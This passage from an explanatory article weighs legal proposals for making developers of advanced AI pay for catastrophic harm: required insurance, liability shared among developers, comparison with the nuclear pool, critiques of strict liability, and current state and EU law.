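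Specialist insurers now sell policies written for AI, but the advertised limits are typically in the tens of millions of dollars. Large developers can get somewhat more. Press reports in October 2025 put OpenAI's cover for new AI risks at up to $300 million, although people familiar with it disagreed about the amount. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the limit. Trout expects the market to fail for limits much above $500 million. The catastrophe bonds proposed for AI developers would at first provide a similar amount.

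At an annual premium of 8% of coverage, a $500 million policy would cost $40 million a year. If the chance of a full payout were 1% a year, the premium would be eight times the expected payout. The policy would also add only about 0.25% to the $200 billion that victims might collect from Anthropic.

### A narrow insurance requirement

Trout's proposed insurance requirement would apply only to the few developers with the most advanced models. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a strong credit rating. The policy could not exclude attacks on infrastructure or harm from biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

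Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell such policies, so Trout suggests two other sources. The developers could set up a jointly owned insurer, or mutual, which is the option Trout prefers, and lend it engineers to assess one another's models. If they failed to cooperate, the government could force insurance companies to form a pool, which would probably charge more. Trout contrasts these arrangements with a requirement for perhaps $100 million of cover against many kinds of AI accident, under which insurers would compete for customers and put little work into understanding catastrophes.

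The required insurance would be affordable. If the annual premium were 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. But most of the companies subject to the requirement can already pay $2 billion. For them, insurance adds almost nothing to what victims could collect, and it weakens the incentive to take care unless the insurer monitors them well.

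Trout accepts that inability to pay is probably not the industry's main problem, and doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. Trout worries more that developers are racing for customers, that their leaders are overconfident, and that each developer has too little reason to pay for safety research its rivals can use. A jointly owned insurer could help with the research, but it would have less effect on the race unless it was willing to delay its members' products.

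### Making developers pay for one another

Friedman would instead make developers share liability for harm that one of them caused but could not pay for. The developer that caused a disaster would ordinarily pay until it had nothing left. The others would then cover the rest, in shares based on how risky each company was. Friedman expects this to make developers monitor one another and share safety tools.

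Suppose five developers each have $200 billion and one does $400 billion of harm. It pays $200 billion and the other four split the rest, paying $50 billion each. If an outside audit would cut the yearly chance of this disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%, each of the four would save an expected $50 million a year, so they would have good reason to insist on the audit. Each developer's saving would be an eighth of the total reduction in expected harm, compared with about 1% for the owner of one reactor in the American nuclear pool. Harm above $1 trillion would exhaust all five companies.

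The weak point is how to measure risk. Friedman suggests a formula that uses computing power, model size and revenue. These measure a developer's size, so a developer that made its models safer without shrinking would owe just as much. The rule would also make rich companies pay for the mistakes of small, careless ones. The rich companies might respond by helping small rivals become safer, or by lobbying to keep them out of the market.

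Friedman also doubts that a developer should always have to go bankrupt before the others pay. Bankruptcy could pass the developer's staff and technology to a less careful owner, or interrupt valuable safety work. But if the others paid sooner, the developer would have less to lose. Friedman suggests treating their payments as a loan to the developer, which would preserve more of its incentive to be careful.

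### Where nuclear power is a poor model

Both proposals resemble the nuclear industry's arrangements, in which reactor owners split the cost of a large accident. But the American nuclear pool includes 95 reactors, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. Each company would owe a large part of the cost, and the disaster would probably lower all their stock prices just when they had to pay.

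Reactor operators could share safety methods without losing many customers, because most of them sold electricity in separate areas. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods, so Friedman would exempt safety agreements between them from competition law. The nuclear operators' own inspections had the most effect when a regulator was ready to close a plant, and no American agency has comparable power over AI models.

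It may also be harder to establish who caused an AI disaster than a nuclear one. Investigators can usually trace a release of radiation to one plant, but a criminal might use several companies' models in one attack, or a model that anyone can download. Nuclear law simplifies payment by directing claims to the plant's operator. Trout has argued for a similar rule for certain AI catastrophes, with developers strictly liable up to a limit and nobody else liable.

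A liability cap could be more harmful in advanced AI than it was in the early nuclear industry. If the law capped damages at $20 billion, a company that could pay $200 billion would owe at most a tenth of that. Its shareholders would still lose money if customers left after a disaster, much as the owner of Three Mile Island lost its reactor. But if customers stayed, the cap would remove most of the financial penalty.

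### When strict liability leaves victims worse off

Many legal scholars favour strict liability for AI because victims may be unable to prove that a developer was careless or that an opaque system was defective. Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Many victims already have health insurance, so they would pay again, through higher product prices, for the developer's liability insurance.

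Suppose each user of an AI product has an average of $10 a year in medical bills from accidents, which health insurance covers. Strict liability makes the product safer and cuts these bills to $8. The developer then has to charge each user $8 to cover damages and, if legal costs equal the damages, another $8 to cover legal costs. The product's price rises by $16, while health premiums fall by at most $10, even if health insurers recover everything from the developer. Counting only medical bills, each user is at least $6 a year worse off.

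Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, argues instead that manufacturers and the businesses that deploy AI should pay for all physical injuries it causes, regardless of fault. Health insurers do not charge people more for using risky AI products, so users have no financial reason to avoid them. Which argument is stronger depends on how many accidents strict liability would prevent, and there is little evidence on that yet.

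Geistfeld's objection has much less force for catastrophes. Victims' own policies may exclude the loss, or their insurers may fail, so there would be less duplicate cover. Many victims would also be bystanders who had never bought the product. This favours keeping strict liability for the largest harms. Tsalidis (2026) proposes doing so in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Strict liability would still not help victims collect more than a developer has.

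Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that liability is inadequate for governing advanced AI and in some respects makes matters worse. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to investigate and reduce the risks before harm occurs.

### What the law requires

No law appears to require developers of advanced AI to insure against catastrophes. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the main state laws on such risks, focus on safety plans and incident reporting. In the European Union, new rules that apply from December 9, 2026 make companies strictly liable for defective software, including AI, but do not require them to buy insurance. Some laws require coverage for particular uses of AI. California, for example, requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to show they can pay $5 million in damages.
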